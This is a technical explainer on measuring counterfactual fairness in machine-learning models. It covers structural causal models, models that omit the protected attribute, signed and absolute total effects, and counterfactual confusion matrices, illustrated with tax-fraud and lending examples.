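# Total effect and counterfactual confusion matrices as measures of counterfactual fairness, with and without the protected attribute

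## Counterfactual fairness and models that do not see a protected attribute

A model's prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if the model would have predicted the same had that person's sex, race or other protected attribute been different. A protected attribute is a characteristic on which decisions should not depend, and someone must decide which characteristics count before any fairness criterion can be applied. Fairness is a concern in lending, insurance, hiring and policing, where organisations train models on records of past decisions that may have been biased. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed the criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) and gave it the mathematical form that later work uses.

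A model either satisfies counterfactual fairness or violates it. Two measures quantify violations. The total effect averages the change in prediction, and the counterfactual confusion matrix counts the decisions that switch. Both require a way of working out what a person's record would have looked like with a different value of the protected attribute.

### Structural causal models and the three steps

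Nobody can observe the income a local would have had as an immigrant, so an analyst has to compute it from assumptions about what causes what. Kusner and colleagues express these assumptions as a structural causal model, a framework from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model consists of observable variables, background factors and equations. The observable variables are the protected attribute, $A$, and the person's other features, $X$. The background factors, $U$, are everything else that makes people differ. No observable variable causes them, and usually no one has recorded them. Each observable variable has an equation that gives its value from its direct causes and its background factors. No variable may cause itself, even indirectly. Any variable that $A$ causes, directly or through other variables, is a descendant of $A$.

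Once the background factors have values, the equations fix everything else. A counterfactual therefore takes three steps, which Pearl named abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the background factors. From the person's recorded $A$ and $X$, work out what $U$ must have been, or which values of it are likely.
2. Change $A$. Replace the equation for $A$ with the alternative value.
3. Recompute the descendants. Run the remaining equations with the new $A$ and the old $U$.

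The output is the person's counterfactual features. Any feature that is not a descendant of $A$ keeps its recorded value. The background factors stay fixed because they make this the same person in both worlds.

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, give an example small enough to work by hand. They base it on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. A tax authority estimates from a person's income, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely that person is to have committed fraud. Nationality, $N$, is the protected attribute, with 1 for a local and 0 for an immigrant, and the assumed equation for income is

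$$\text{Income} = 0.5 + 0.2N + U.$$

Being a local adds 0.2 to income, and $U$ stands for everything else that raises or lowers it. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his background factor is $U = 0.9 - 0.5 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$. If he were an immigrant, $N$ would be 0 and $U$ would still be 0.2, giving an income of $0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7$. Similarly, an immigrant with a recorded income of 0.7 has $U = 0.2$ and would have had an income of 0.9 as a local. The paper's worked steps mix up the two codes for $N$, so the figures here follow the equation instead.

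Bob's record determines his background factor exactly, because there is one equation and one unknown. Valério and colleagues call this kind of counterfactual deterministic. Often a record does not determine the background factors exactly. If several factors affect one feature, the first step gives a range of possible values with a probability for each, and the counterfactual features also have a range of possible values.

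### The definition in symbols

Kusner and colleagues state the criterion in terms of probabilities so that it covers both situations. A predictor $\hat{Y}$ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features $X = x$ and protected attribute $A = a$,

$$P\big(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\big) = P\big(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\big)$$

for every possible prediction $y$ and every other value $a'$ that the attribute could take.

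Here $\hat{Y}$ is the model's prediction and $Y$ is the outcome it is meant to predict. The subscript $A \leftarrow a'$ means that the analyst has set the attribute to $a'$ and recomputed its descendants, and $(U)$ means that the background factors stay as they were. $P$ is a probability over whatever remains uncertain about those factors. The left-hand side sets the attribute to the value it already has, so it describes the prediction the person actually receives. The condition after the vertical bar, $X = x, A = a$, is the evidence about one real person that goes into the first step, so it is the same on both sides even though the counterfactual features differ from $x$. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, and the person's background factor is known exactly, as Bob's is, then the equation holds if and only if the recorded features and the counterfactual ones produce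 the same output.

Kusner's criterion holds constant only those things that do not causally depend on $A$. People sometimes paraphrase it as changing the attribute with everything else held equal, which is a different test. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), for instance, describes a loan decision that should stay the same if the applicant's race or gender were different and all other attributes remained constant. If all other attributes were held constant, Bob the immigrant would still earn 0.9, and any model that takes income but not nationality would pass automatically.

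The original criterion treats every route by which $A$ reaches the prediction as suspect, and one may reasonably object to that. In a supplement, Kusner and colleagues discuss the University of California, Berkeley, where in the 1970s women were admitted at a lower rate than men, largely because they tended to apply for courses that rejected more of their applicants. Someone who regards the choice of course as the applicant's own will not want the counterfactual to change it. For such cases, Kusner and colleagues offer a path-dependent version, which holds chosen features at their recorded values and lets the change in $A$ act only along the routes judged unfair. Which routes are unfair is a moral question that data cannot settle. In Bob's case, one must decide whether a fraud model may use the 0.2 that comes with being a local.

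### Leaving the attribute out

An unaware model is trained without the protected attribute $A$ among its inputs, to keep it from depending on $A$. Kusner and colleagues call the corresponding standard fairness through unawareness, under which an algorithm counts as fair so long as it does not explicitly use $A$. The model may still depend on $A$ through other features that act as proxies, from which $A$ can be partly guessed.

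Suppose the fraud score in Bob's case is 1 minus income, and the model never receives anyone's nationality. Bob scores 0.1 but would have scored 0.3 as an immigrant, so the model is unaware but not counterfactually fair. The gap is 0.2 for everyone, whatever their background factor.

Immigrant status affects decisions less evenly than scores. If the authority investigates everyone with an income below 0.8, it does not investigate Bob as a local but would if he were an immigrant. The same is true of every local with an income from 0.8 up to just under 1.0, while the authority would investigate a local with an income of 0.75 either way. Immigrants with incomes between 0.6 and 0.8 would have avoided investigation had they been locals. The decision is unfair only for people whose actual and counterfactual incomes fall on opposite sides of the 0.8 threshold.

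It is tempting to conclude that the attribute should go and its proxies with it. Kusner and colleagues have an example in which removing the attribute is what does the damage. An insurer wants to predict accidents, $Y$. Aggressive driving, $U$, causes accidents and also a taste for red cars, $X$. People of a certain race, $A$, buy more red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In linear form, with all coefficients non-zero,

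$$X = \alpha A + \beta U, \qquad Y = \gamma U.$$

An ordinary regression of accidents on car colour alone gives a prediction $\lambda X$, where $\lambda$ is not zero. Changing race from $a$ to $a'$ moves that prediction by $\lambda\alpha(a' - a)$, so drivers pay for their race through the colour of their cars. A regression on car colour and race together gives

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{\gamma}{\beta}X - \frac{\alpha\gamma}{\beta}A = \gamma U.$$

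The race term exactly cancels the part of car colour that race explains, leaving only aggressive driving, so the model that uses race is counterfactually fair and the unaware model is not. The same correction works in the tax example, where income minus $0.2N$ is 0.7 for Bob in both worlds, but only a model that receives $N$ can subtract $0.2N$.

However, this cancellation depends on race having no effect on accidents. In a second example from the same paper, gender directly affects graduates' later success through discrimination. A regression that includes gender learns this discrimination, so its predictions change with gender. Adding the protected attribute may therefore remove the unfairness or increase it, depending on the causal structure.

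*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example from health care. It discusses a trial in which software chose each week whether a patient at risk of misusing opioid painkillers would get a short automated call, a longer automated call or a call from a human counsellor. The software based its choice partly on the pain patients reported. Earlier research had found that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons. Software trained on those reports could underestimate their pain and send them fewer counsellor calls, even if ethnicity was not an input. Zhang and colleagues present this as a possible harm and do not report that it happened in the trial.

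### Three levels of model

Kusner and colleagues show that any predictor that uses only non-descendants of $A$ is counterfactually fair, because changing $A$ does not change them. The background factors are also non-descendants, so a predictor may use them if the developer can estimate them. Kusner and colleagues use this result to define three levels of model, each with stronger assumptions than the one before.

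At Level 1, the predictor uses only recorded features that are not descendants of $A$. The developer needs to know which features those are, but nothing else about the causal structure. Few features may qualify. In the tax example none do, because income is a descendant of nationality, so a Level 1 model would have to give everyone the same score.

At Level 2, the developer assumes that unrecorded factors, such as a student's knowledge, influence the recorded features, and infers a probability distribution for these factors from each person's record. The predictor then uses the inferred factors as inputs. The developer has to choose the factors using knowledge of the field, because they cannot be determined from the data alone.

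Level 3 requires fully specified equations, so that the background factors can be calculated exactly from the record. A common form models each feature as a part explained by its causes plus an error term, and the predictor takes the error terms as inputs. The tax authority would then score people on $U = \text{Income} - 0.5 - 0.2N$.

Level 1 differs from unawareness because an unaware model drops $A$ but keeps everything $A$ has caused, while a Level 1 model drops both. At least one later paper has treated the two as interchangeable. Ricardo Silva, one of Kusner's co-authors, objected strongly in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024), describing the approaches as diametrically opposed. Levels 2 and 3 differ even more from unawareness, because the developer normally needs each person's $A$ to infer the background factors.

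Kusner and colleagues tested the levels on survey data about 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance test scores, with race and sex as protected attributes. They judged that race and sex had affected all the recorded features, which left none that Level 1 could use. They compared the other two levels with an unaware model and with one that used all the features plus race and sex. The comparison used root mean squared error, a standard measure of typical prediction error.

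| Model | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | grades, test score, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | grades, test score | 0.894 |
| Level 3 | the parts of grades and test score that race and sex do not explain | 0.918 |
| Level 2 | inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

Making the predictions fair reduced accuracy slightly. To see whether the first two models were unfair, the team generated artificial students from the fitted Level 2 model, once with the recorded race and sex and once with these changed. Changing race shifted the full model's predictions and, to a lesser extent, the unaware model's. Changing sex had no noticeable effect on either model's predictions, because sex had hardly any effect on grades or test scores in the fitted equations. These results assume that the Level 2 model describes the world correctly, as the team acknowledges. They show that unawareness would fail for race if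 grades and test scores arise as the team assumed, and that the size of the failure depends on how strongly the attribute affects the remaining inputs.

### How the criterion differs from group measures

Most fairness audits use group measures, which compare the predictions or errors of recorded groups and involve no causal model. Demographic parity requires that the groups receive positive predictions at the same rate, and equality of opportunity requires this only among people whose true outcome was positive. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds calibration, under which a given prediction should mean the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. These measures compare locals with immigrants, who are different people, whereas counterfactual fairness compares Bob with himself had he been an immigrant. Rosenblatt and Witter nevertheless argued,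 in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022), that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are equivalent. Silva accepts that in the simplest causal set-ups a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, but shows that a predictor can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. His counterexample scores people by how far they stand above or below their own group's average, in units of that group's spread. With normally distributed features, the scores have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. But whether Bob would keep his score as an immigrant depends on how closely people's standing as locals tracks the standing they would have as immigrants. No data can reveal this, since nobody is observed in both situations. The two criteria coincide only under an assumption about that relationship, for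 example that every local would earn exactly 0.2 less as an immigrant.

### Four cases of a missing attribute

Unawareness is a property of a model, but researchers also describe data by saying that a protected attribute is missing or unavailable. *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2024), for example, covers the literature on enforcing fairness when the attribute is missing. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) points out that protected attributes are used at several stages. Developers may use them to train a model or to adjust its output afterwards, and auditors use them to evaluate it. An attribute can be absent at one stage and present at another, so it helps to distinguish four cases.

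The attribute may be missing from the model's inputs, which makes the model unaware. The omission is usually deliberate, and Wang and colleagues distinguish leaving an attribute out on purpose from not having it at all. For example, the tax authority may hold everyone's nationality in a register but not pass it to the fraud model. In experiments on American census survey data, Tomar likewise hides race and sex from training and from later adjustments but keeps the complete labels for evaluation. The claim that the two measures cannot be used on unaware models concerns this case, in which the auditor may still have every label.

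The protected attribute may be missing from the audit data, the records used to measure a trained model's fairness, whether or not the model uses it. An outside auditor might receive incomes and fraud scores without nationality, although the model took nationality as an input. The attribute may still exist elsewhere. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) deals with organisations whose internal records lack the attribute while a separate dataset contains it.

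The protected attribute may be recorded for only some people. According to Tomar, people sometimes decline to give it to the organisation assessing them, and the organisation's records may be inconsistent. Whether the attribute is missing can also depend on the attribute itself. Wang and colleagues mention job applicants who withhold their gender in fields dominated by the other sex because they fear discrimination. Tomar simulated both random and uneven gaps. In some runs, a random share of the labels remained, from 80 per cent down to none. In others, a majority group, defined by race and sex together, kept its labels at a set rate, and every other group kept them at a quarter of that rate.

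Finally, the protected attribute may not be recorded anywhere. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomašev et al., 2021) treats sexual orientation and gender identity as the typical examples, because information about them is highly sensitive and some aspects of them cannot be measured. An auditor then has no register or second dataset to consult. A dataset with an inferred attribute, meaning one guessed from proxies, still belongs to this case because there is no record to check the guess against.

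## The total effect as a measure of unfairness

For one person, the total effect of a protected attribute is the change in the model's prediction when the attribute changes and its descendants change with it. Bob's fraud score would be 0.2 higher if he were an immigrant, so his total effect is 0.2 in size. To get one number for a whole dataset, some researchers average the signed changes, so a rise for one person offsets a fall for another, while others average the absolute values. Both call the result "the total effect", although a model can score zero on the first version and the maximum on the second.

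### Two formulas with one name

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder*, use the signed version. They built a neural network that generates counterfactual records, and they needed a measure to check it against. For a yes-or-no prediction, the average total effect is

$$\mathrm{TE}_{\text{avg}} = P\big(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a_1} = 1\big) - P\big(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a_0} = 1\big).$$

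The first term is the probability of a positive prediction if everyone had the value $a_1$, and the second is the probability if everyone had $a_0$. For a numerical score, average scores replace the probabilities. The formula also works for recorded outcomes, and Kim and colleagues mostly apply it to income in American census data.

They also report a version restricted to people who share some observation $o$:

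$$\mathrm{CE}(o) = P\big(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a_1} = 1 \mid o\big) - P\big(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a_0} = 1 \mid o\big).$$

The paper calls this the counterfactual effect. Across four groups in the census data, defined by race and native country, the effect of gender on income ranged from 0.13 to 0.20, compared with 0.19 overall.

The unsigned version appears in Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, and in Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*. Both papers propose ways of training counterfactually fair models. Their measure is the mean absolute total effect,

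$$\mathrm{TE}_{\text{abs}} = E\,\big|\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a} - \hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}\big|,$$

where $E$ is the average over people, $a$ is a person's own value of the attribute and $a'$ is the other value.

To estimate either quantity on a test set of $m$ people, an auditor runs the model twice for each person. The first run uses the recorded features and gives $\hat{y}_i$. The second uses the counterfactual features, and the changed attribute if the model takes it as an input, and gives $\hat{y}'_i$. The estimates are

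$$\widehat{\mathrm{TE}}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i\,(\hat{y}_i - \hat{y}'_i), \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{TE}}_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\hat{y}_i - \hat{y}'_i|,$$

where $s_i$ is $+1$ for people whose recorded value is $a_1$ and $-1$ for people whose recorded value is $a_0$.

Omitting $s_i$ can hide a large effect. In the tax example, being a local lowers everyone's fraud score by 0.2, so the recorded score minus the counterfactual score is $-0.2$ for every local and $+0.2$ for every immigrant. With equal numbers of each, the plain average is zero. Including $s_i$ makes every difference the change from immigrant to local, so the average is $-0.2$, which is correct.

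Zuo et al. and Zhou et al. also compute the absolute version separately for each group, calling the results $\mathrm{TE}_0$ and $\mathrm{TE}_1$. The overall figure can hide a difference between the groups. For a model that Zuo et al. trained on census data without any fairness constraint, the value was about 0.19 for one sex and 0.25 for the other.

Papers do not always distinguish between the two formulas. Zhou and colleagues describe the total effect as a common metric and cite both Kim's paper and Zuo's for it, although Kim's formula is signed. Kim and colleagues use both ideas in one paper. When they train a model to be fair, they penalise the size of the change in each person's prediction, but in the total effect they report afterwards, positive and negative changes can cancel.

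### Four people on whom the measures disagree

The average total effect is never larger in size than the mean absolute total effect. The two are equal in size when everyone's prediction moves in the same direction, as the fraud scores do. When some people gain and others lose, their effects offset each other in the average, so the average total effect is smaller in size.

Suppose a lender offers subsidised loans to people with incomes of at least 0.8 but less than 1.0. People below the range might not be able to repay, and people above it do not qualify for the subsidy. Incomes follow the same equation as in the tax example, so being a local adds 0.2. The four applicants are a local and an immigrant with $U = 0.2$, and a local and an immigrant with $U = 0.4$.

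| Applicant | Income as an immigrant | Decision | Income as a local | Decision | Change from immigrant to local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, $U = 0.2$ | 0.7 | refuse | 0.9 | approve | +1 |
| Local, $U = 0.4$ | 0.9 | approve | 1.1 | refuse | −1 |
| Immigrant, $U = 0.2$ | 0.7 | refuse | 0.9 | approve | +1 |
| Immigrant, $U = 0.4$ | 0.9 | approve | 1.1 | refuse | −1 |

Nationality decides the outcome for all four people, but the average total effect is $(1 - 1 + 1 - 1)/4 = 0$ because the positive and negative effects cancel. The mean absolute total effect is $(1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1$, the highest possible value for a yes-or-no decision.

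Looking at locals and immigrants separately does not help here, because the signed changes also cancel within each group. Kim's conditional version helps if the observation includes both income and nationality, because each applicant then forms a group of one. With broader groups, more of the changes can cancel.

Effects would also cancel under a rule with only a minimum income if being a local raised pay in some trades and lowered it in others. An auditor who reports only the signed total effect is therefore assuming that the attribute shifts everyone's prediction in the same direction.

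The absolute figure also loses information, because it does not show who benefits or how the changes are spread. A value of 0.2 could mean that every immigrant loses or that half of them gain. A mean absolute total effect of 0.02 on a score could mean that everyone's score moves by 0.02, or that one person in fifty moves from 0 to 1 and nobody else moves. Reporting both versions, with the absolute one broken down by group, removes some of this ambiguity and takes no extra work, because both come from the same pairs of predictions.

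### When zero means counterfactually fair

*SPARC* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2024), a paper on fairness in medical imaging, defines the signed total effect and treats counterfactual fairness as equivalent to its being zero. The example of the four applicants also shows that this equivalence is false. Counterfactual fairness does imply a total effect of zero, because if changing the attribute leaves each person's distribution of predictions unchanged, the average is unchanged too. But the average can stay the same while every individual prediction changes.

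For the absolute version, Zhou and colleagues state the corresponding equivalence that a predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if its mean absolute total effect is zero. They assume in their proof that a person's record determines the background factors exactly, as Bob's income determines his. The equivalence holds without that assumption if the prediction is a fixed function of the recorded features and the attribute. Such a model's actual prediction is certain given someone's record. Under Kusner's definition, the counterfactual prediction must have the same probability distribution as the actual one, so it must certainly equal the actual prediction. The difference is then zero for every background factor compatible with the record, and so is its average size. Conversely, the average size can be zero only if every difference is zero (apart from cases with probability zero), which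 makes the two distributions identical.

The equivalence can fail when the prediction also depends on chance or on unrecorded factors. For example, a lender might toss a coin for each applicant, approving locals on heads and immigrants on tails. Both groups have a 50 per cent chance of approval, so the lender satisfies Kusner's definition. But if the analyst treats the coin as a background factor and keeps the same toss in the actual and counterfactual worlds, every decision switches and the mean absolute total effect is 1. If the analyst tosses again for the counterfactual, half the decisions switch and the measure is 0.5. Comparing each applicant's *probability* of approval in the two worlds gives zero, which describes this lender better. An auditor of a model with random outputs should therefore compare probabilities where they are available.

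This kind of randomness arises in practice in the method of Zuo and colleagues, which draws one set of background factors at random from those compatible with a person's record and gives it to the predictor. They prove that the resulting predictor satisfies Kusner's definition, but they measured mean absolute total effects between 0.01 and 0.11 for it. Separate random draws for the actual and counterfactual records could explain some of this, and errors in the estimated causal model could explain the rest.

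An attribute with more than two values needs more than one comparison. With three nationalities, each person has two counterfactual records, and a model may treat two of the nationalities alike and the third differently. Counterfactual fairness then requires a total effect of zero for each alternative value.

### The raw gap between groups

An auditor who has no causal model can still compute the raw gap, the difference between the groups' actual rates of positive predictions:

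$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = a_1) - P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = a_0).$$

Demographic parity requires the raw gap in predictions between the groups to be zero. Unlike the average total effect, this gap includes differences that the attribute did not cause.

Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, describe a company that hires everyone with a high level of education and nobody else. In their example, education makes people less religious, to the point that the company hires every non-believer and no believer. The raw gap is therefore 1 in size, the largest possible, but the total effect of religion is zero, because changing an applicant's religion would change neither their education nor the company's decision.

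They go on to divide the raw gap into three parts. The direct part comes from the decision-maker's own use of the attribute. The indirect part comes through features that the attribute affects, which are called mediators and written $W$. The remainder, which they call spurious, comes from differences between the groups that the attribute did not cause. With $a_0$ as the starting group, the split is

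$$E[\hat{Y} \mid a_1] - E[\hat{Y} \mid a_0] = \underbrace{E[\hat{Y}_{a_1, W_{a_0}} \mid a_0] - E[\hat{Y} \mid a_0]}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{E[\hat{Y}_{a_1} \mid a_0] - E[\hat{Y}_{a_1, W_{a_0}} \mid a_0]}_{\text{indirect}} + \underbrace{E[\hat{Y} \mid a_1] - E[\hat{Y}_{a_1} \mid a_0]}_{\text{spurious}}.$$

The subscript $a_1, W_{a_0}$ means that the model receives $a_1 $ as the attribute while the mediators keep the values they have under $a_0$. Each intermediate term is added once and subtracted once, so the three parts always add up to the raw gap. Zhang and Bareinboim reverse the direction of the indirect and spurious changes and subtract them, which gives the same result.

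In the tax example, suppose the fraud score is 1 minus income, plus 0.1 if the person is an immigrant. Suppose also that locals are older on average, and that their extra experience gives them a mean $U$ of 0.25, compared with 0.20 for immigrants.

| Situation | Average fraud score | Change | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants as they are | 0.40 | | |
| The model reads them as locals, but their incomes stay the same | 0.30 | −0.10 | direct |
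| Their incomes also rise to what they would have been as locals | 0.10 | −0.20 | indirect |
| Actual locals | 0.05 | −0.05 | spurious |

The raw gap is −0.35 and the total effect is −0.30. The direct and indirect parts add up to the total effect among immigrants, which equals the average total effect here because nationality changes everyone's score by the same amount.

Splitting the disparity into direct, indirect and spurious effects helps in choosing a remedy. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulated examples, the raw gap was 0.352. Closing the direct path would have reduced it to 0.277, closing the indirect path to 0.306, and closing the spurious path to 0.121. An audit based on the total effect would have missed the spurious path, the largest source of the disparity.

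An effect that is "spurious" in the technical sense can still be harmful. Zhang and Bareinboim use the term for redlining, in which banks refuse to serve certain districts and so turn away more people of one race. If race and district are merely correlated in the causal model, the total effect of race does not include redlining. But if, in the model, race affects where people live, district is a mediator and the total effect includes redlining in full, so the same bank can pass or fail depending on this assumption.

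A gap near zero may also be misleading. In another of their simulations, changing the attribute along either the direct or the indirect path alone moved the probability of the outcome by about 0.8, but changing it along both at once gave a total effect of −0.006. The raw gap was 0.009. When paths interact in this way, the sizes of the direct and indirect effects also depend on which path is changed first, unlike in linear models such as the tax example.

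Error rates raise the same difficulty. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, consider a simplified version of COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. They compare three classifiers. The first uses only race, the second only prior convictions, which race affects in their model, and the third only demographic features such as age, which are correlated with race but not caused by it. They set up the data so that all three have a gap of 1 in false positive rates between black and white defendants. Changing a defendant's race would alter the predictions of the first two classifiers but not the third. The total effect therefore separates causal from non-causal disparities, but it cannot distinguish between a classifier that uses race directly and one that uses prior convictions.

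### Causal paths that some people consider legitimate

Under the total effect, as under Kusner's criterion, every path from the attribute to the prediction counts as a violation. Tian and colleagues consider this too restrictive, since some diseases occur mainly in one sex. If a diagnostic model's predictions could not depend on sex at all, even through signs of the disease itself, they could not reflect a real difference in risk.

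The accuracy lost in this way has an exact minimum under the assumptions of Zhou and colleagues, who take the attribute to be independent of the background factors and the record to determine those factors. For a two-valued attribute coded 0 and 1 and squared error, even the best counterfactually fair predictor has an expected error higher than the best unrestricted one by

$$\mathrm{Var}(A)\; E_U\Big[\big(E[Y \mid U, A = 1] - E[Y \mid U, A = 0]\big)^2\Big].$$

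The term in round brackets is the effect of the attribute on the true outcome for people with the same background factors. In Kusner's insurance example, race does not affect accidents, so fairness does not increase the mean squared error. If the attribute shifted everyone's outcome by 0.2 and the two groups were of equal size, the increase would be $0.25 \times 0.2^2 = 0.01$. The formula gives the same result whether the shift comes from biology or from discrimination, so it cannot be used to decide whether the shift should influence predictions.

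Path-specific measures leave out effects that pass through legitimate paths, as Kusner's path-dependent version does by keeping certain features at their recorded values. Suppose 0.15 of the 0.2 that locals gain in income comes from their occupations, and 0.05 from higher pay for the same work. If the tax authority regards occupation as a legitimate influence, Bob's counterfactual income as an immigrant is 0.85 instead of 0.70, and his fraud score changes by 0.05 instead of 0.2. He stays above the threshold of 0.8 for investigation, so the decision about him is now fair, although it was unfair by the original criterion.

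How much an exemption matters depends on the data. When Zuo and colleagues exempted education in the census data, the mean absolute total effect of an ordinary model fell from 0.23 to 0.19, while exempting class of employment made almost no difference. They also point out that path measures differ. Another version sets the attribute to a chosen baseline value along the unfair paths and keeps each person's true value along the others. Auditors who agree on which paths are unfair may therefore report different numbers.

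Tian and colleagues allow sex or race to affect a prediction through the true diagnosis, but not through other traces in an X-ray. This is reasonable if the recorded diagnosis is accurate and the disease itself is not a product of unfair treatment. However, their introduction cites a case in which the recorded target caused the unfairness. Commercial software used in American hospitals gave black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients because it used health costs as a measure of health. An auditor who exempted the path through recorded costs would have exempted the bias that made the software unfair.

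Some people make the opposite objection, that the total effect permits too much. The corrected score from the tax example, income minus $0.2N$, has a total effect of zero only because a direct effect of −0.2 cancels an indirect effect of +0.2. People who think a fair procedure never uses the protected attribute will call this discrimination. Zhang and Bareinboim associate that view with the legal doctrine of disparate treatment, and contrast it with disparate impact, which concerns unequal outcomes.

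They also propose a limit on such corrections, based on the American legal principle that affirmative action must be narrowly tailored. A direct preference for the disadvantaged group should be no larger than the gap that the other paths produce, so that it does not reverse the gap. In the tax example, immigrants' average income is 0.25 below that of locals, with 0.20 of the difference indirect and 0.05 spurious. Any bonus for immigrants from 0 to 0.25 would satisfy the limit. A rule against using nationality requires a bonus of 0, counterfactual fairness requires 0.20, and equal average scores require 0.25. Judging a model fair because its total effect is zero therefore assumes that 0.20 is the right correction.

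## The counterfactual confusion matrix

For a yes-or-no decision, an auditor can count the people whose outcome changes in the counterfactual and record the direction of each change. In *The Matrix Reloaded*, Pinto, Carreiro and colleagues (2024) arrange these counts in a table called the counterfactual confusion matrix. An ordinary confusion matrix compares a classifier's predictions with the true outcomes. The counterfactual version replaces the true outcome with the original prediction and compares it with the model's prediction on the same person's counterfactual features.

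### The four cells and their rates

| | Counterfactual prediction positive | Counterfactual prediction negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Original prediction positive** | consistent positive (CP) | switched to negative (SN) |
| **Original prediction negative** | switched to positive (SP) | consistent negative (CN) |

A positive prediction is whichever answer the model codes as 1. It may be welcome, like a loan approval, or unwelcome, like a fraud investigation.

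Three rates follow from the cells:

$$\mathrm{SR} = \frac{SP + SN}{CP + CN + SP + SN}, \qquad \mathrm{PSR} = \frac{SP}{SP + CN}, \qquad \mathrm{NSR} = \frac{SN}{SN + CP}.$$

The switch rate (SR) is the share of all predictions that change. The positive switch rate (PSR) is the share of originally negative predictions that become positive, and the negative switch rate (NSR) is the share of originally positive predictions that become negative. The formulas for PSR and NSR give the false positive and false negative rates in an ordinary confusion matrix. Here they measure changes from the model's original predictions, which may be wrong, so they are not error rates.

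The switch rate can look reassuring when a model rarely gives one of the two answers. Suppose a model gives 5 of 100 applicants a positive prediction. Four of those five would lose it in the counterfactual, and one of the other 95 would gain it. The switch rate is only 5 per cent, but the negative switch rate is 80 per cent. For such cases Pinto and colleagues propose the counterfactual Matthews correlation coefficient:

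$$\mathrm{CMCC} = \frac{CP \cdot CN - SP \cdot SN}{\sqrt{(CP + SP)(CP + SN)(CN + SP)(CN + SN)}}.$$

The coefficient is 1 when no prediction switches and −1 when they all do. A value near 0 means the original predictions are little help in guessing the counterfactual ones. For the 100 applicants it is 0.29, which is a much clearer warning than a switch rate of 5 per cent. If the model gives everyone the same prediction in either the actual or the counterfactual world, the denominator is zero and the coefficient is undefined.

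### A separate matrix for each group

Pinto and colleagues recommend computing the rates separately for each group, because a combined matrix can hide who benefits. The four people from the previous section illustrate this. The lender approves incomes from 0.8 up to 1.0, and the tax authority investigates incomes below 0.8.

| Decision-maker | Group | CP | SN | SP | CN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
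| Lender | locals | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lender | immigrants | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tax authority | locals | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tax authority | immigrants | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the groups are combined, the lender has two switches in each direction and the tax authority has one in each direction, so neither seems to favour anyone. The separate matrices show that the lender's switches run both ways within each group, while both of the tax authority's switches put immigrants at a disadvantage. The tax authority would investigate one of the locals if he were an immigrant, and it would not investigate one of the immigrants if she were a local.

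Pinto's thesis, *Bias Discovery and Mitigation in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets out the same measures and marks the direction with an arrow. $\mathrm{PSR}_{w \to m}$ is the positive switch rate when women's records are presented to the model as men's. A value of 0.40 suggests that the model associates men with positive outcomes. But if $\mathrm{PSR}_{m \to w}$ is 0.35, men also gain many positive predictions when their records are presented as women's. The conclusion is then much less clear, so an auditor needs the rates in both directions.

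As a rule of thumb, Pinto and colleagues take a high positive switch rate for a group as a sign of bias against it, and a high negative switch rate as a sign of bias in its favour. This works for loans and jobs, but the interpretation is reversed for fraud investigations, because a person who switches to positive is worse off.

### The link with the total effect

For yes-or-no predictions, both versions of the total effect can be read off the matrix. Code a positive prediction as 1 and a negative one as 0, and subtract each person's counterfactual prediction from the original. The difference is 0 if the prediction is consistent, $+1$ if it switched to negative and $-1$ if it switched to positive. Its absolute value is therefore 1 for every switch and 0 for everyone else, so with $n$ people

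$$\widehat{\mathrm{TE}}_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat{y}_i - \hat{y}'_i| = \frac{SP + SN}{n} = \mathrm{SR}.$$

The mean absolute total effect is the switch rate under another name.

For the average total effect, the differences for people with $A = 1$ keep their sign and add up to $SN_1 - SP_1$. Those for people with $A = 0$ are reversed, as before, and add up to $SP_0 - SN_0$. Hence

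$$\widehat{\mathrm{TE}}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{SN_1 - SP_1 + SP_0 - SN_0}{n}.$$

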